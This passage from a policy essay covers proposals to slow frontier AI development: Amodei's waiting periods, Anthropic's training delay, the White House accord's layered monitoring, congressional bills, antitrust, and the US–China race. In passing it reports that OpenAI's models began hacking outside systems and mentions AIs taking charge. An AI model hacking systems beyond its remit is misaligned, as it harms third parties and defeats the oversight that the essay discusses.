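days, as long as the work takes longer than the wait. So the rule does little when AI helps only a little and a great deal when AI does most of the research. That is a good feature in a rule against runaway acceleration. These figures treat research as the only constraint, however, and a large training run also takes time that better ideas can't entirely remove.

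The rule has weaknesses. A company could get around it by building a series of small improvements, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Once the waiting period ends, developers can use the new model to speed up research, so each generation can still arrive sooner than the one before.

Compliance with the fifth principle would be harder to measure. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new capability metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Safety has no such metric, so someone would have to judge whether safety gains matched capability gains.

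Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait than the one Amodei recommends. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model to research ways of making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. This exception may be hard to enforce, since safety research can also make models more useful. In the example of doubled research speed, Anthropic's rule adds 7 days, while Amodei's proposal for the whole industry would add 30 to 45. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

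The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work was not far enough along. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 people from other work to safety and security. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model.

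### What binds anyone now

No American law limits how fast a company may improve its models. Anthropic's waiting period, training delay and arrangement with METR are all voluntary. If Anthropic decided to drop them, METR could complain in public but couldn't make the company keep them.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

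- Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of these four layers limits the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

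Outside auditors and board committees would improve on what some companies had before, but they depend on executives acting on bad news. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Several members of Congress want something stronger. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would put government evaluators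 inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If frontier models keep improving at twice the old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, they would advance as much in those 18 months as they used to in three years. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democrats to be more willing to act when they take control of Congress in January, but notes that the White House may be unreceptive.

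Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also thinks that following the new rules shouldn't protect a careless company from lawsuits. These positions make it harder to accuse him of seeking a weak federal law to replace stronger state ones.

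### Who should decide

People who agree that AI should slow down still disagree about who should choose the pace. Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, objects to letting the industry choose it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and Amodei could revise them whenever they got in the company's way.

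Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, would be tempted to apply for one. If the evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's employees, the money would probably come from the company's investors. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

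Amodei partly answers this in his November essay. He now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, and wants agencies or licensed testers to be able to block a model. METR has also shown some independence by publishing its view that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much progress had accelerated. But Anthropic decided what to redact, and METR needed the company's permission to be there.

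The arrangement used in bank supervision is better than the voluntary one. The federal agency that supervises national banks charges them fees and pays its own examiners. Senior examiners generally have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A law could set up the same arrangement for AI evaluators, though the pay would still have to be high enough to attract people who understand frontier models.

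*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving the choice to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Ordinary people have a good claim to decide how much risk they should bear for how much benefit. An assembly could set a general limit on risk but would be too slow to decide whether a particular training run should continue, so it would still need inspectors and a government willing to enforce its decisions.

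Other critics suspect that pacing serves AI companies' commercial interests. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that Amodei's concern about safety is genuine. But he argues that the rapid improvement of models has created several problems that a slower pace would ease for the companies that make them. One is a "capability overhang", in which models can do more than customers have learned to use. Thompson also rejects the case for caution itself, because he doubts that anyone can foresee the future well enough to justify it and has "faith in humanity figuring things out along the way".

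The stock market's reaction slightly supports Thompson's commercial argument. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced its delay. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to harm the company much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had been volatile since its debut.

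A company's motives matter less if someone else writes and enforces the rules. A factory owner might support a pollution law because it hurts a dirtier competitor, and the law may still clean the air. Thompson's argument is a good reason for lawmakers to check how each rule would affect competition, but it doesn't show that slower training wouldn't make AI safer.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

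Competitors who agree to limit what they produce often break American antitrust law, because customers pay more or get less. An agreement among AI companies to improve their models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as an important obstacle to coordinated pausing.

On September 18, 2026, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers saw the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

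The subscribers would probably need to show more than similar public statements. In 2007, the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior by competitors doesn't by itself establish an illegal agreement. But companies that did agree couldn't count on safety as a defense. An engineers' society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected that argument in 1978 and said, in effect, that Congress should decide whether competition is too dangerous in an industry.

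*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggests that companies could hold safety talks without one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce inquiry in November also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

A broad antitrust exemption would be risky because outsiders can't easily tell a safety agreement from a cartel. Companies have no safety reason to discuss prices, divide up customers or limit sales of models that have already passed their tests, so guidance could keep these off limits while allowing companies to share information about dangerous failures. If Congress set the waiting period itself, companies could obey it without agreeing with each other on anything. So antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to voluntary pacing than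 to pacing required by law.

### Washington, Beijing and the American lead

Neither government embraced Amodei's plan. Trump has dismissed calls for AI regulation, and Parekh writes that Washington called the September proposal a hoax. Beijing also rejected it, and would have had little reason to like the terms, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting its access to advanced chips.

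The United States and China have cooperated to a limited extent. In November, Amodei praised the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't require anyone to slow AI development.

The American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months, limits how much the United States can slow down alone. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and both sides are improving at the same pace. If American developers halve their pace, the Chinese will catch up in a year. By then, the Americans will have delayed the frontier by six months. In general, a leader can't delay the frontier by more than its lead without being overtaken. Amodei wants an extra year or two, so he needs a larger lead or an agreement with China.

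The calculation is more favorable if AI has doubled the pace of American companies but not Chinese ones. Halving the American pace would then bring it down to the Chinese pace, and the lead would stay the same. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, a slowdown would also help by giving them less to copy. Nobody has shown that either effect is large enough to provide the time Amodei wants.

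According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States can slow China by other means and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security measures. Tighter export controls could preserve the lead, but they could also increase what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, which makes a race more dangerous. In their formula, doubling both the lead and the enmity leaves the leader's chance of avoiding disaster unchanged.

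In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what an American lead in AI is supposed to achieve. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. These questions weaken the case for accepting a large risk of losing control to stay a few months ahead, though they don't show that a Chinese lead would be harmless.

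### Stopping altogether

Some safety advocates think pacing is far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, didn't sign the 2023 letter because he thought its call for a six-month pause understated the danger. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

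The campaign for a ban has grown since then. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

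In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. A ban has to apply before anyone builds the dangerous system, so it has to be based on warning signs, which some of today's models may already show.

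In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Some of these companies were also facing a lawsuit for supporting a slowdown.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but considers Anthropic's safeguards "woefully inadequate". Amodei's strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company stays near the frontier and persuades others to copy its safety practices. As evidence, Amodei says that new employees often tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz likes this effect, but a leading company also encourages others to build stronger models, and he thinks this harm outweighs the benefit when even the best safety practices are not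 good enough. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the least doomed alternative he knows to letting AIs take charge is not building superintelligent AI at all.

Amodei acknowledges that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

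Much of this dispute depends on how long alignment will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, even with AI helping. The American lead is much shorter, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. A US-led slowdown might be enough if Amodei is right that a year or two would achieve a great deal, but if Lifland is right, it would use up the lead and leave most of the problem unsolved.

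Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In the two-developer game, pausing first makes sense if China is likely to do what the United States does, but it is a serious mistake if China would race regardless, although the United States could limit the damage by resuming quickly.

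### An accelerationist reason to slow down

People who want faster progress may also have a reason to support pacing, which *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

The long halts that followed nuclear accidents show how this could be true. If an AI disaster would lead governments to stop frontier training for two years, a six-week delay would save time on average as long as it lowered the chance of such a disaster by more than about six percentage points. For a ten-year halt, a reduction of about 1.2 points would be enough.

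The argument fails if the extra six weeks don't make an accident less likely, or if governments wouldn't stop training after an accident. It also supports only delays that are short compared with the halt they might prevent. An accelerationist could reasonably accept Anthropic's six weeks on these grounds and still reject the many years Lifland wants.
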